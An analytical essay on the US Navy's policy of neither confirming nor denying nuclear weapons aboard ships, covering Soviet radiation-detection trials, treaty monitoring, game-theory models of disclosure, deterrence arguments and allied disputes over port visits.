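The Soviet team's Sovietnik system could work without anyone boarding the ship. A helicopter carrying neutron counters with a total area of 2.5 square meters flew slowly past, and a computer divided the readings into ten zones along the ship's length. The operators treated a zone as containing nuclear material only if its count exceeded the expected background by more than three standard deviations, a level that random fluctuations alone should rarely reach. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) includes the readings from two passes of the ship, which had the warhead in zone 7.

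| Distance from ship | Zone | Counts per second above background | Threshold | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | 7 | 6.87 | 2.49 | Yes |
| About 30 m | 8 | 2.58 | 3.07 | No |
| About 30 m | 9 | 2.33 | 2.32 | Maybe |
| About 76 m | 7 | 2.92 | 2.73 | Yes |
| About 76 m | 8 | 1.21 | 2.58 | No |
| About 76 m | 9 | 1.26 | 2.72 | No |

The thresholds differ because the helicopter spent between seven and thirteen seconds on each zone in the table, and a longer count gives a lower threshold.

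From 30 meters, the reading in zone 7 was almost three times the threshold and took about ten seconds to obtain. From 76 meters, the warhead's reading exceeded the threshold by less than a fifth of a count per second.

That second detection probably involved some luck. Moving from 30 to 76 meters should have cut the signal by a factor of about 6.4, from 6.87 counts a second to 1.1, which is well below the threshold. Fetter and von Hippel also give the signal at that distance as about one neutron a second. The other nine zones, which had no warhead, averaged 0.9 counts a second above the expected background on the same pass. The background estimate was probably a little low, perhaps because of the ship effect, and an ordinary upward fluctuation could account for the rest.

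The opposite risk is a false alarm, which may have occurred in zone 9, at one end of the ship. On the closer pass, its reading exceeded the threshold by 0.01 counts per second, and Belyaev and colleagues marked it "maybe". The farther pass found nothing there. If the *Slava* had only one nuclear weapon aboard, as its navy said, the closer reading was a false alarm. Everyone knew which zone held the *Slava*'s declared weapon, but with an unfamiliar ship the flight crew would have had to fly past again. The system displayed its first results in the cockpit so that the crew could decide whether to make another pass.

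Another Soviet group sailed a landing ship along the side of the cruiser with an array of eight gamma-ray detectors but did not find the warhead. The detectors used sodium iodide, which measures energy much less precisely than germanium. In the article that JPRS translated, the array's builders explain that detection is generally difficult because, at the most useful gamma-ray energies, the surroundings can produce 100 to 1,000 times as much background as the detector itself.

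### Soviet readings of American ships

The Soviet navy had already used the helicopter system on ships without their captains' consent. According to Belyaev and colleagues, tests in the Black Sea and the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979 included several NATO ships, and the system detected nuclear weapons on some American ones. The four they named were the frigate *Truett*, the aircraft carrier *America* and the destroyer *Barry*, all inspected in January and February 1978, and the *Mount Baker*, which transported weapons and was inspected in April 1979. The helicopters inspected the *Barry* again in May 1979. For each inspection, they gave the date and the ship's latitude and longitude.

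They did not publish the readings, the distances or the number of ships on which they found nothing. Under NCND, the US Navy would not say whether they were right. The authors had a motive to exaggerate, since several of them worked at the institute that built the system and their government was arguing that such detection could support a treaty. But the *Slava* results make the claim believable, because they show that the equipment could detect a plutonium warhead near the deck from 30 meters, and a helicopter can get that close to a ship on the open sea.

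The 1978 and 1979 readings can't have come from nuclear Tomahawks, which first went to sea several years later. If the readings were correct, the system had detected some of the Navy's older nuclear bombs, depth charges or short-range missiles.

### Monitoring a limit

A treaty would have required more than finding one warhead on one day. The Office of Technology Assessment was not surprised by the American result on the *Slava*, since few researchers had doubted that a sensitive detector would register an unshielded warhead. It was more concerned with whether a cheater could redesign, shield or move the warheads, and whether both governments would allow thorough searches of their ships. Its 1992 study reached different conclusions about missiles at sea and on land.

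The office concluded that the United States could monitor the day-to-day deployment of cruise missiles at sea by combining several methods, possibly including inspections aboard ships. But it judged that no plausible system could reliably detect small numbers of illegal missiles.

The prospects were much worse on land. The treaty that banned intermediate-range ballistic missiles in 1987 had been easier to monitor because each missile had to pass through a few facilities that were hard to bypass, such as the plant that joined the first-stage motor to the upper stages, and inspectors could wait at the gate. Cruise missiles did not have to pass through any such facility. They were small, and the factories that made them could look like any other light industry. A government could take airframes from its conventional missiles and warheads from its air-launched ones, then join them at a secret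 site. It could even avoid suspicious flight tests, because legal tests of conventional missiles would exercise most of the same parts.

The office therefore thought that no monitoring system could find a hidden stockpile, although inspections would force a cheater to build and run secret facilities. It also expected that preparations to load the missiles would be very hard to detect. A ship in port could load them within hours, so a correct finding on Monday that a destroyer had no nuclear weapons would not show whether it carried any on Wednesday.

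The US Navy objected to inspections aboard its ships partly because they would have broken NCND. It also feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about the ships' weak points, their mix of weapons and the techniques that made submarines quiet. The withdrawal of 1991 and 1992 removed most of the NCND objection for as long as the nuclear missiles stayed ashore, but inspectors could still have learned the Navy's other secrets.

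### Tags and seals

Under some proposals, inspectors would do most of the checking on land. In one scheme that the Office of Technology Assessment examined, every cruise missile would pass through a special facility on shore. Inspectors there would confirm that the missile was conventional, for instance by passing gamma rays through it. They would then attach a tag, a marker that nobody can copy, to identify that missile as approved, and put a seal on its canister that would show whether anyone had opened it since the last inspection. Later they would only have to check the tags and seals.

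If foreign inspectors read the tags at the dock or during maintenance, they would not have to board a warship, but a determined cheater could take unapproved missiles to sea and remove them before the next check. Reading the tags aboard ship would make that harder, but it would require the visits the Navy opposed.

The technology was also immature. In 1992 only one kind of tag, which used reflective particles and was nicknamed "glitter paint", was fully developed and had survived deliberate attempts to defeat it. Seals for missile canisters, such as nets of optical fiber, were at an early stage. The START negotiators had considered tags and seals for mobile ballistic missiles and rejected them.

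Cochran proposed a similar package for surface ships, with detectors at shore facilities, tags and seals on both canisters and launchers, and short-notice inspections using equipment like that on the *Slava*. He relied on George Lewis, a member of a Stanford team who was also aboard that day. Lewis said that the crew of any surface warship that fired cruise missiles apparently could not move a complete missile below deck without cutting through the deck. A warhead alone would be easier to hide, but the sealed canisters were meant to stop anyone from installing one at sea. The package could have given good evidence about the missiles in a ship's launchers, but it would not have ruled out secret stockpiles on land. The two navies never tried it, because the withdrawals of 1991 came first.

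### What a rival, a host and a resident could know

A rival navy has the best chance of learning something about a particular surface ship, because it can follow the ship, fly past several times and compare the readings. A strong signal from one part of a ship without a reactor would be good evidence of a plutonium weapon there. A weak signal or none would prove little, since a weapon could still be aboard but shielded, deep in the hull or made without plutonium. The American launchers would have been harder to check than the *Slava*'s, because many Tomahawks stood in vertical tubes set into the deck, with the ship's structure between them and a detector at the side.

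The helicopter would be useless against a submerged submarine, because a few meters of seawater stop nearly all the neutrons. The Virginia-class submarines that are to carry the SLCM-N also have reactors. A rival would know that the class could carry the missile and how many launch tubes each submarine had, but it would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages or official declarations to learn which submarines had the missile aboard. Nor could it have used detectors to check the yearly declarations made alongside START, except perhaps to catch a large violation.

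A host government has more time to check a visiting warship than a rival has at sea, because the ship may stay at the same berth for days. Fetter and colleagues estimate that an hour's count could detect an unshielded plutonium warhead from 40 meters or more, so a detector on the quay or a harbor boat might pick one up under good conditions. Steel and uneven background radiation would shorten the range, and a foreign warship does not have to let local officials aboard for a closer look. A host that measures and finds nothing therefore still can't honestly assure its citizens that the ship has no nuclear weapons. It can also ask the visiting government in confidence, or refuse the visit.

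A resident of the port can learn almost nothing from instruments. A consumer dosimeter measures only the overall level of radiation, and Meduza notes that granite can distort its reading, while a warhead is barely distinguishable from the background at 10 to 20 meters. The detector that identified the *Slava*'s warhead had to be cooled with liquid nitrogen and placed within a few meters. Residents otherwise have only the ship's class, its visible launchers and whatever the government chooses to publish. When the US Navy removed its nuclear Tomahawks, people in the ports also had to rely on the Navy's statement that it had done so.

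## The official reasons for silence about warheads

The Department of Defense's scripted answer gives three reasons for NCND: to "deny militarily useful information to potential or actual enemies", to make nuclear deterrence more effective, and to help protect the weapons, especially from sabotage and terrorism. The department's instruction doesn't elaborate, so anyone assessing these reasons has to supply the premises. The answer also leaves out two purposes the Office of Technology Assessment listed in 1992: unrestricted visits to foreign ports, and freedom to sail through waters that other countries had declared nuclear-free.

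All three official reasons require unarmed ships to keep quiet along with the armed ones.

### Why unarmed ships must stay silent

Suppose a navy has 100 ships and has put nuclear weapons on 20 of them. An observer knows both numbers but not which ships are armed. If every captain refuses to answer, the observer should put the chance at 20 percent for each ship. Now suppose that 40 of the 80 unarmed ships truthfully deny having nuclear weapons. The 20 armed ships are among the 60 that are still silent, so the chance for a silent ship rises to 33 percent. If $d$ unarmed ships deny, the chance for each silent ship is

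$$p = \frac{20}{100-d}$$

| Unarmed ships that deny | Ships still silent | Chance that a silent ship is armed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 20 | 80 | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 100% |

The first 20 denials raise the chance that a silent ship is armed by five percentage points, and the last 20 raise it by fifty. A navy could therefore tolerate denials from a few unarmed ships, but not a general practice of denial. Crews of unarmed ships have a motive to speak, since many harbors will be more welcoming if they can say they carry no nuclear weapons.

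This is a case of unraveling, in which silence suggests bad news because everyone with good news is free to prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers will assume the worst, the seller does best to state the true number, even without competitors.

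The same could happen with ships if ports preferred those with fewer warheads. Crews with none would say so. Crews with one would then say "at most one" to avoid suspicion of having more, and so on, until only the crews of the most heavily armed ships had nothing to gain by speaking.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

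Both results depend on three conditions that often fail. First, the speaker must be able to prove the claim. A jeweler can prove a diamond's weight, but Grossman points out that a doctor can't easily prove that they are the best ulcer doctor in the world. Second, speaking must have little downside for the speaker. Third, the audience must know that the speaker has the information. Otherwise, the speaker may be silent out of ignorance, as an AI developer that has not tested its model properly sometimes could be.

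A ship without nuclear warheads can easily say so, and everyone assumes that the Navy knows what is aboard. Proof is harder, since the port would have to send inspectors onto the ship. But a port that trusts the Navy not to lie will believe a denial without proof. Unraveling can then occur, as ships without nuclear warheads deny carrying them and observers infer that the silent ships are carrying some. The policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) prevents this by ordering all captains to give the same answer, so an observer who knows about the order learns nothing from a captain's reply.

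### Denying information to an enemy

The argument from military secrecy might run as follows:

1. An enemy that knew which ships had nuclear weapons could fight more effectively.
2. The enemy can't easily find this out for itself.
3. Official answers, including denials from unarmed ships, would help it find out.
4. So officials should not answer for any ship.

A list of nuclear-armed destroyers could help an enemy at war, which may not have the means to attack every American destroyer. One objection is that the enemy would attack any destroyer within reach anyway, because conventional Tomahawks are dangerous too. But suppose 20 of 100 destroyers are nuclear-armed and the enemy can sink only 20 ships. With the list, it could destroy every nuclear-armed one. Choosing at random, it would expect to hit four, or six or seven if 40 ships without nuclear weapons had already identified themselves.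 The list is therefore very useful to an enemy that mainly wants to destroy nuclear weapons. It is less useful in a conventional war, where the enemy might even use it to avoid hitting a nuclear weapon by accident.

One argument for secrecy is that the enemy can't find out for itself which ships carry nuclear warheads. The Soviet navy apparently detected warheads on American ships from helicopters, which weakens this argument for surface ships in peacetime but hardly affects it for submarines. In a war, a helicopter would have trouble getting close enough. Such readings also soon go out of date, whereas an up-to-date official list would cover the whole fleet.

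The claim that any official answer would help an enemy is harder to defend when the question is about the distant past. The Department of Defense instruction sets no date after which officials may answer. Knowing which destroyers had a TLAM-N aboard in 1989 would not help an enemy choose which ships to sink in 2026. The Navy could reply that old records would show how it distributed its missiles, for instance whether it concentrated them on a few vessels, and that it may distribute the SLCM-N the same way. That is a reasonable argument for waiting some years before answering, but it hardly justifies permanent silence.

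### Deterrence and Brooks's argument

The argument from deterrence needs different premises:

1. Nuclear weapons deter better if an enemy can't destroy them by striking first.
2. Spreading them among many ships, without saying which, makes them harder to destroy.
3. The enemy will still believe that the weapons are out there.
4. So silence about individual ships strengthens deterrence.

Linton Brooks, a Navy captain and then director of arms control on the national security staff, defended the nuclear Tomahawk along these lines in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1988–89. As the Office of Technology Assessment summarized the case, the missiles added to the US nuclear reserve and complicated Soviet defenses because the Navy could put them on many vessels that the Soviet Union couldn't target. They also gave neither side much reason to shoot first in a crisis, because a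 Soviet first strike couldn't destroy them and they flew far more slowly than ballistic missiles, which made them unsuitable for an American one.

This was an argument for the missile, but silence makes the spreading more effective. If 20 of 100 ships are armed and the enemy doesn't know which ones, it has to consider all 100 as targets instead of 20, even though the Navy has bought no extra warheads.

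Critics could object that nuclear Tomahawks added little to deterrence, because they were only a small fraction of the United States' long-range arsenal and its ballistic missile submarines were even harder to find. Ford (2020), in *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II*, introduced a Pentagon paper that answers this objection for the SLCM-N. It argues that Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons in a regional war if it expected every available American response to risk a much larger exchange or to fail against Russian air defenses. A cruise missile on a nearby submarine would give the president a limited response that was hard to block. If that is right, the missile adds to deterrence, but that doesn't show that the Navy must conceal which submarines carry it.

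The need for silence about warheads is less obvious for submarines than for surface ships, because the ocean already hides submarines. An enemy that learns a particular submarine has nuclear missiles still has to find it. The Navy's best reply is that submarines come into port, where an enemy can identify them and try to follow them out. If the Navy didn't reveal which submarines had nuclear missiles, the enemy would have to follow many of them instead of a few.

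Silence is also in tension with the need for an enemy to believe that the weapons are deployed. The Pentagon paper holds that regional nuclear forces deter through their "known ability" to impose unacceptable costs, and a ship with a 20 percent chance of being nuclear-armed is less frightening than one that definitely is. But an enemy usually faces several ships. If five of the 100 ships, chosen at random, are near a conflict, the chance that at least one is nuclear-armed is 68 percent. With ten ships, it is 90 percent.

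The government can also announce that the weapon exists without saying where it is. A May 1988 article in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, a private naval association, recommended a public statement that nuclear cruise missiles would be available to defend NATO in an emergency. According to the article, the statement could leave out exact numbers and locations because deterrence depended on "credible uncertainty". The United States handled the TLAM-N in roughly this way, which shows that the deterrence argument supports silence about which ships carry the weapon, along with openness about its existence.

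Uncertainty, however, also gives an enemy planning a nuclear first strike a reason to attack the 80 ships without nuclear weapons. Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that warhead ambiguity can lead an opponent to misjudge a weapon even before launch, which could cause escalation. If the enemy knew that a ship had no nuclear weapons, it would not have to wonder whether the Tomahawks aboard were nuclear.

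The Navy keeps unarmed ships silent because their denials would expose the armed ones. Denials would do that only if the enemy believed them, and denials the enemy believed could also calm it in a crisis. The Navy can fairly argue that the exposure matters more, but it can't give this reason for silence and also argue that no enemy would believe a denial in a crisis.

### A model of deterrence by doubt

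Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyzed silence by a country that may have no advanced weapons. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden Iraq's enemies.

In their model, a small power starts out unarmed and faces a big power known to be armed. The small power's leader first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who are cheap and never make mistakes. The big power's leader then decides whether to attack. This leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack; a hawk, who wants to attack in any case; or an opportunist, who will attack a country known to be unarmed but can be deterred by weapons. The small power's leader is probably normal but may be "crazy",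 meaning more likely to do something like share the weapons with terrorists. Neither leader knows the other's type.

Grossman's reasoning suggests that an armed leader would invite the inspectors in, so that a refusal would reveal weakness. Unraveling can fail here because a leader who shows off weapons may look crazy, which could provoke the attack that the weapons were meant to prevent. The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power's capabilities come out and another in which they never do. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone.)

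When the capabilities always come out, the small power always tries to arm, because opportunists will attack it if they see that it is unarmed. Doubt gives an unarmed country some protection, so a normal leader has less reason to pay for weapons. With no inspections, the normal leader is indifferent between investing and not investing when

$$k = \sigma\gamma q$$

Here $k$ is the cost of the program, $\sigma$ is its chance of success, $\gamma$ is how much the weapons would help in an attack, and $q$ is the chance of an attack. If the program costs 4, works half the time and is worth 16 in an attack, the leader will invest only if the chance of attack is above 50 percent. The doubt can't come entirely from bluffing, because if normal leaders hardly ever armed, more opportunists would risk an attack and arming would become worthwhile again.

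The big power can gain from not knowing whether the small power is armed. Hawks and doves never lose from this, since they would act the same way with or without the information, and they prefer a small power that is less likely to arm. Opportunists give up information they would have used, so they gain only if weapons are expensive enough for doubt to discourage the small power, but not so expensive that it would have stayed unarmed even under inspection.

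Doubt about whether the small power is armed may help or hurt it. If it is unarmed, the doubt prevents some attacks, but if it is armed, some opportunists will attack by mistake because they lack the proof that would have deterred them.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message first. In one equilibrium, hawks and doves send a conciliatory message, while some opportunists make a tough demand for inspections, which leads the small power to arm. This works only if hawks are not too common relative to doves. Otherwise, the small power won't trust the conciliatory message.

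These results depend on the assumption that the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed country alone. They also depend on the assumption that the big power would rather fight an armed country than leave weapons with a crazy leader. Without the second assumption, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The model leaves out prestige, which a government can get only from weapons that people know about.

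This model gives little support to NCND. Doubt is valuable to Saddam because it deters opportunists who would attack if they knew he was unarmed. The United States faces few such opportunists because it is a known nuclear power, and a rival that learned that a certain destroyer had no nuclear missiles would still have to fear retaliation from elsewhere. A looser parallel is that a navy that can make an enemy suspect 100 ships by arming 20 may want fewer warheads than one that has to arm every ship it wants the enemy to fear.

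### Sabotage and terrorism

For security against attackers other than an enemy navy, the argument would be:

1. Someone may try to steal, seize or damage a nuclear weapon aboard a ship.
2. Knowing which ship has one would help them.
3. They probably can't find out unless someone with access tells them.
4. So nobody with access should say.

A successful terrorist attack on a nuclear-armed warship could have such bad consequences that even a small reduction in the risk may justify a good deal of secrecy, although terrorists would have easier targets than a ship with an armed crew. Attackers would not need to set off a nuclear explosion. Scattering plutonium around a harbor might be enough, as might getting close enough to the ship to make the news.

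A better objection is that anyone can find the government's missile silos on a map, which suggests that it doesn't think secrecy about location is essential to security. But the silos are underground, on American soil, and the military designed them for weapons whose location would be known. A ship visiting a foreign city depends partly on the local police and may be tied up close to a public road. So the security argument for secrecy is reasonably strong for ships in port, and much weaker for ships at sea, where few terrorists could reach them.

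Silence might not keep attackers from finding out which ships carry nuclear warheads, because extra guards on one pier could give a ship away. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the safety and security measures for moving and storing warheads have recognizable signs, though it thought a determined government could hide them. The Navy could give ships with and without nuclear warheads the same visible protection, at some expense.

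Radiation detectors are less of a threat to secrecy from terrorists than to secrecy from a rival navy. A terrorist group is unlikely to have a helicopter carrying neutron counters, and a small detector would have to get very close to the warhead. The group is more likely to learn about warheads from careless talk by the crew, which makes the Navy's ban on repeating even rumors easier to understand.

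### When no ship has a nuclear weapon

All three arguments apply only if some ships are armed. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the withdrawal announced in 1991 had "effectively nullified" NCND for every vessel except the ballistic missile submarines. It called "contorted" the argument that the Navy might keep the policy in case the weapons ever returned. It reasoned that the Navy could not refuse to confirm or deny that weapons were aboard while complying with a presidential order to remove them.

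When no ship carries nuclear weapons, silence is not needed to keep enemies from identifying armed ships or terrorists from stealing warheads. Refusing to answer could even make an unarmed ship a more attractive target. Doubt could still deter a rival that suspected the United States of secretly keeping some weapons aboard, but the Navy would then be benefiting from disbelief in the president's word. Ballistic missile submarines provide most of the deterrence at sea, and rivals already know their purpose.

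Still, the office was too quick to call the logic contorted. A captain can obey both an order to remove weapons and an order not to talk about them. Silence during years when ships carry no nuclear weapons can also help conceal the weapons' later return, because the Navy won't have to change its answer when the missiles come back. Silence about unarmed ships protects armed ones in the same way.

Congress sets the SLCM-N's deadlines and debates its budget in public, so a rival will probably know roughly when the first missiles go to sea. Decades of silence about submarines without nuclear weapons would mainly hide the exact date and which submarines carried the missile first. The Navy has announced no plans to put the missile on destroyers, so silence about them protects only the option of doing so later.

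## How silence affects allies, crises and arms control

The official reasons for NCND all concern enemies, saboteurs and terrorists. But many of the people who wanted to know what American warships carried lived in friendly countries, and some of their governments preferred not to know.

### Port visits

During the Cold War, the US policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons (NCND) let several allies ban those weapons from their territory while relying on American protection. When a destroyer called at one of their ports, the captain said nothing about its weapons, and the host government told voters it had no reason to think the Americans were ignoring the ban. The Navy kept its access to the port, and the host government avoided a dispute that could have damaged the alliance or led to its defeat in an election. *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case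 of New Zealand*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says allied governments preferred to be unable to confirm that nuclear weapons came into their ports.

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1974 that NCND was meant to let the American government "consort with foreign governments to fool their own people". He thought many governments would accept nuclear weapons as long as their people did not find out. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) quote this testimony in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*, a study of Australia's experience.

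The arrangement was either a service to the alliance or a deception, depending on what voters understood. A government could have told them that it banned nuclear weapons, did not check for them, and did not expect the Americans to mention a violation. That would have been honest, but it would have given voters reason to ask what the ban was for. Kristensen, in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*, points out that NCND required the host to be ambiguous too. If a host announced that it had worked out for itself that one ship had no nuclear weapons, its silence about the next ship would suggest that ship did.

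New Zealand would not accept American silence about which ships carried nuclear weapons. In 1984 it declared that it would no longer admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. When the United States proposed a visit in early 1985, New Zealand asked for a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons. The United States instead chose the destroyer *Buchanan*, which could carry nuclear anti-submarine rockets, and New Zealand turned it away. The Reagan administration then canceled joint exercises, cut back intelligence sharing and ended its commitment to defend the country. Defense relations did not begin to improve until 2012.

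New Zealand had not asked the Navy to confirm or deny anything. *N.Z., Danish nuclear policies differ*, a July 1986 newspaper article in Papers Past, explained that the bill before parliament would require the prime minister to judge each ship. According to CSIS, the ships' published specifications would have made this fairly easy. Washington was therefore punishing an ally for proposing to draw its own conclusions in public. It feared that other allies would do the same, one after another.

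Denmark also banned nuclear weapons in peacetime, but it made no judgment about individual ships. The US embassy counted 13 port visits there in 1985, according to another article in Papers Past. One was by the battleship *Iowa*, which carried Tomahawks.

In April 1988 the Danish parliament voted to remind visiting warships of the ban. *The 1988 National Election* (Kristensen, 2004) stresses that the resolution did not require captains to say anything. The Danish government nevertheless argued that the resolution conflicted with NCND and asked US Secretary of State George Shultz for a statement of concern, which he issued the next day. The prime minister called an election over the issue, but neither side won a clear mandate, and a minority government of the right stayed in power. In June the foreign minister sent every embassy a note that restated the ban and expressed respect for NCND.

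Washington avoided mentioning the Danish ban in its reply to the note because the State Department reasoned that acknowledging it would create an assumption that visiting ships had no nuclear weapons aboard. A month later the Navy sent a destroyer that could carry them. Kristensen regards such visits as routine violations of the ban. He does not prove what was aboard that destroyer, but retired US Navy officers had said that ships commonly kept nuclear weapons aboard during port calls.

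Japan also had a public ban, but the Japanese and American governments put their understandings in secret documents. Scappatura and Tanter call the result a polite fiction, in which the Japanese government publicly assumed that the Americans complied while privately accepting that they did not. They also cite a 1990 Greenpeace study in which State Department sources said that the "highest officials" of NATO countries could find out what a ship carried but could not act on the information. If that is right, Halperin's charge was largely fair, because some ministers could learn what they were refusing to tell their parliaments.

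### Australia's exception and its return to silence

In the early 1980s Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, insisted that American B-52 bombers flying through the north of the country be unarmed. The US government privately assured him that they were unarmed and, at Australia's request, said so publicly. Scappatura and Tanter call this the only exception to NCND anywhere in the world.

The next Australian government kept the arrangement, saw no need for inspections, and explained why it believed the assurance. Gareth Evans told the Senate in 1986 that bombers on low-level navigation flights carried no weapons, for safety reasons, and that the US Air Force did not guard the aircraft in Darwin the way it guarded nuclear weapons.

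NCND survived this exception. A few denials cast little suspicion on the cases where the United States stays silent, and these covered only a training program whose aircraft had no reason to be armed. An exception for a destroyer on patrol would be harder to make. But Washington had made an exception when an ally insisted, so its refusal to accommodate New Zealand a few years later was a political choice.

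By 2009 Australia had stopped insisting on knowing whether visiting US ships carried nuclear weapons. When a senator asked Angus Houston, the head of the armed forces, whether US ships coming for an exercise would have them, Houston replied that Australia would not know, because "We do not ask." He could have pointed out that the United States had publicly removed such weapons from its surface ships in 1992.

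The question became more pressing when Australia agreed to host up to six B-52s at a time at Tindal, an air base in the Northern Territory, where new facilities were due by the end of 2026. The US Air Force has 46 B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons and 30 converted to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2023 Senator Jordan Steele-John asked which kind would come. The foreign minister, Penny Wong, asked for time to consult. Greg Moriarty, the top civil servant in the defense department, then read a prepared statement saying that Australia "understood and respected" NCND.

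That did not answer the question, which was about what the bombers could carry, not what was aboard. The US government had already given Russia detailed information about the conversions under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, but Australian senators could not learn from their own government what the bombers could carry. Anyone who knows what to look for can also tell from the outside whether a B-52 has been converted.

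Moriarty also cited the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty, which forbids Australia to let anyone station nuclear weapons on its territory but allows visits by foreign aircraft and ships. The treaty does not specify how long a visit may last. Scappatura and Tanter report that Australia wanted this left vague to protect its military cooperation with the United States. The government can therefore admit a visiting nuclear-armed bomber without breaking the treaty.

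The government also claims to have "full knowledge and concurrence" of what the American military does in Australia. Richard Marles, the defense minister, said in 2023 that this meant understanding the purposes of American activities, not the details of each task. In August 2024 a radio interviewer asked him whether Australia would know if visiting bombers had nuclear weapons, and he said "we will know". In December 2025 Senator David Shoebridge asked officials whether that was true. Moriarty said he had nothing to add.

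Scappatura and Tanter conclude that the government either does not know what is aboard, in which case its claim to sovereignty is weak, or knows and will not say, in which case voters cannot hold it to account. Not knowing seems worse. Elected ministers keep many military secrets on the public's behalf, but a minister who has agreed not to ask what is aboard gives up even the chance to object in private.

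Shoebridge also asked about submarines. From 2027, US Virginia-class submarines are to rotate through a base near Perth, and the class is due to carry the SLCM-N in the 2030s. Shoebridge wrongly said the missile would be deployed the following year. Hugh Jeffrey, a senior defense official, erred in the other direction, saying there was no confirmation that the Virginia class would carry it and calling the question "very hypothetical". Nobody offered the reassurance that no American attack submarine had carried a nuclear weapon since 1992. If the government waits until the missile is in service to discuss it, the submarines will already have been using the base for years.

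### Misreading a launch

In a crisis, an enemy that does not know what American ships carry might misjudge a missile in flight. The best-known version of this worry concerns ballistic missiles. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to put low-yield nuclear warheads on some of its submarines' Trident missiles. Narang (2018) argued in *The Discrimination Problem* that no enemy could tell such a missile from an ordinary Trident.

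A Trident can carry up to eight warheads, each of 100 or 455 kilotons, so a full load is between 0.8 and 3.6 megatons. Before some Tridents were given a single small warhead, Narang argued, a Trident launch could only mean all-out nuclear war. Afterward, a launch might mean anything from about 20 kilotons to 3.6 megatons, and early-warning systems cannot measure a warhead's yield before it explodes. A government that wrongly assumed the warhead was small could lose its cities or its nuclear arsenal, so Narang expected it to assume the worst and retaliate before the missile landed.

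Long (2018), in *Discrimination Details Matter*, replied that Russia had lived with this problem for decades, because Britain draws its Tridents from the same pool as the United States and has long had a low-yield warhead for them. Long also disputed the figure of eight warheads per missile. The United States had 240 deployed Tridents, and eight warheads on each would have made 1,920, over New START's limit of 1,550 for the whole deployed arsenal. Each missile almost certainly carried five or fewer, and Russian inspectors could check a sample. The Pentagon also wanted the small warhead mainly to respond to limited Russian nuclear use. Having just used a small weapon itself, Russia would probably recognize a single missile as a limited response.

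The British precedent shows that the problem existed before the American warhead. It does not show that the problem is harmless, because nobody has ever fired a Trident in war. Long's point about inspections no longer applies, because New START has expired. His point about context still holds, and it applies to cruise missiles too.

Narang said a nuclear cruise missile might be "a less bad option" because it carries only one warhead and flies differently from a Trident. An enemy is unlikely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. The worry is instead that an enemy will mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one, and there is some historical evidence on this risk.

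In early 1991 the Navy fired almost 300 conventional Tomahawks at Iraq while the nuclear version, the TLAM-N, was still at sea. Nobody is known to have mistaken one for a nuclear attack, not even the Soviet Union, whose border was only a few hundred kilometers from Iraq. The Navy fired many more in later wars, but by then the TLAM-N was in storage and the US government had said so.

The 1991 record is reassuring about wars like the one against Iraq, but it is weak evidence about what Russia or China would do if American cruise missiles were heading for its own territory. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Moscow knew the missiles were meant for Iraq.

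Russian officials raised this fear in October 2025, when Washington was considering giving Tomahawks to Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would see a long-range missile coming and know it might be nuclear. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, said nobody could tell a nuclear Tomahawk from a conventional one in flight.

The United States had dismantled the last nuclear Tomahawk warheads more than a decade earlier, and nobody was proposing to give Ukraine nuclear weapons. Russia was also firing Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukraine, a type Trachtenberg describes as nuclear-capable. The Russian statements seem more like an attempt to pressure Washington than real confusion. They also show that an adversary can claim to fear a weapon long after its owner has publicly scrapped it.

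### Misjudging weapons before launch

Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, argues that confusion over whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional is a more serious danger before launch than after. Confusion after launch has remained theoretical, with the probable exception of Hiroshima, but before launch, conventional weapons have been mistaken for nuclear ones (false positives) and nuclear weapons for conventional ones (false negatives).

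In 1962 the Soviet Union sent about 80 coastal-defense cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so the US military planned an invasion without allowing for the warheads. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. That belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have led to a Soviet one.

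Acton gives three reasons why mistakes before launch could be worse than mistakes after it. First, they can last for days or weeks, which gives governments time to act on them. Second, a false negative before launch can lead a government to attack something it would otherwise have left alone, whereas one after launch does not make escalation more likely. Third, any country can misjudge an enemy's forces in a crisis, but only the United States and Russia can fire nuclear weapons before an incoming missile explodes.

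Suppose a Chinese commander in the 2030s is deciding whether to sink a Virginia-class submarine. If the commander wrongly thinks it carries only conventional missiles, China may unintentionally destroy American nuclear weapons and face a much stronger reaction than it expected. If the commander wrongly thinks it carries nuclear missiles, the submarine's approach may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Defenders of NCND would answer that this doubt should make the commander hesitate to attack any such submarine.

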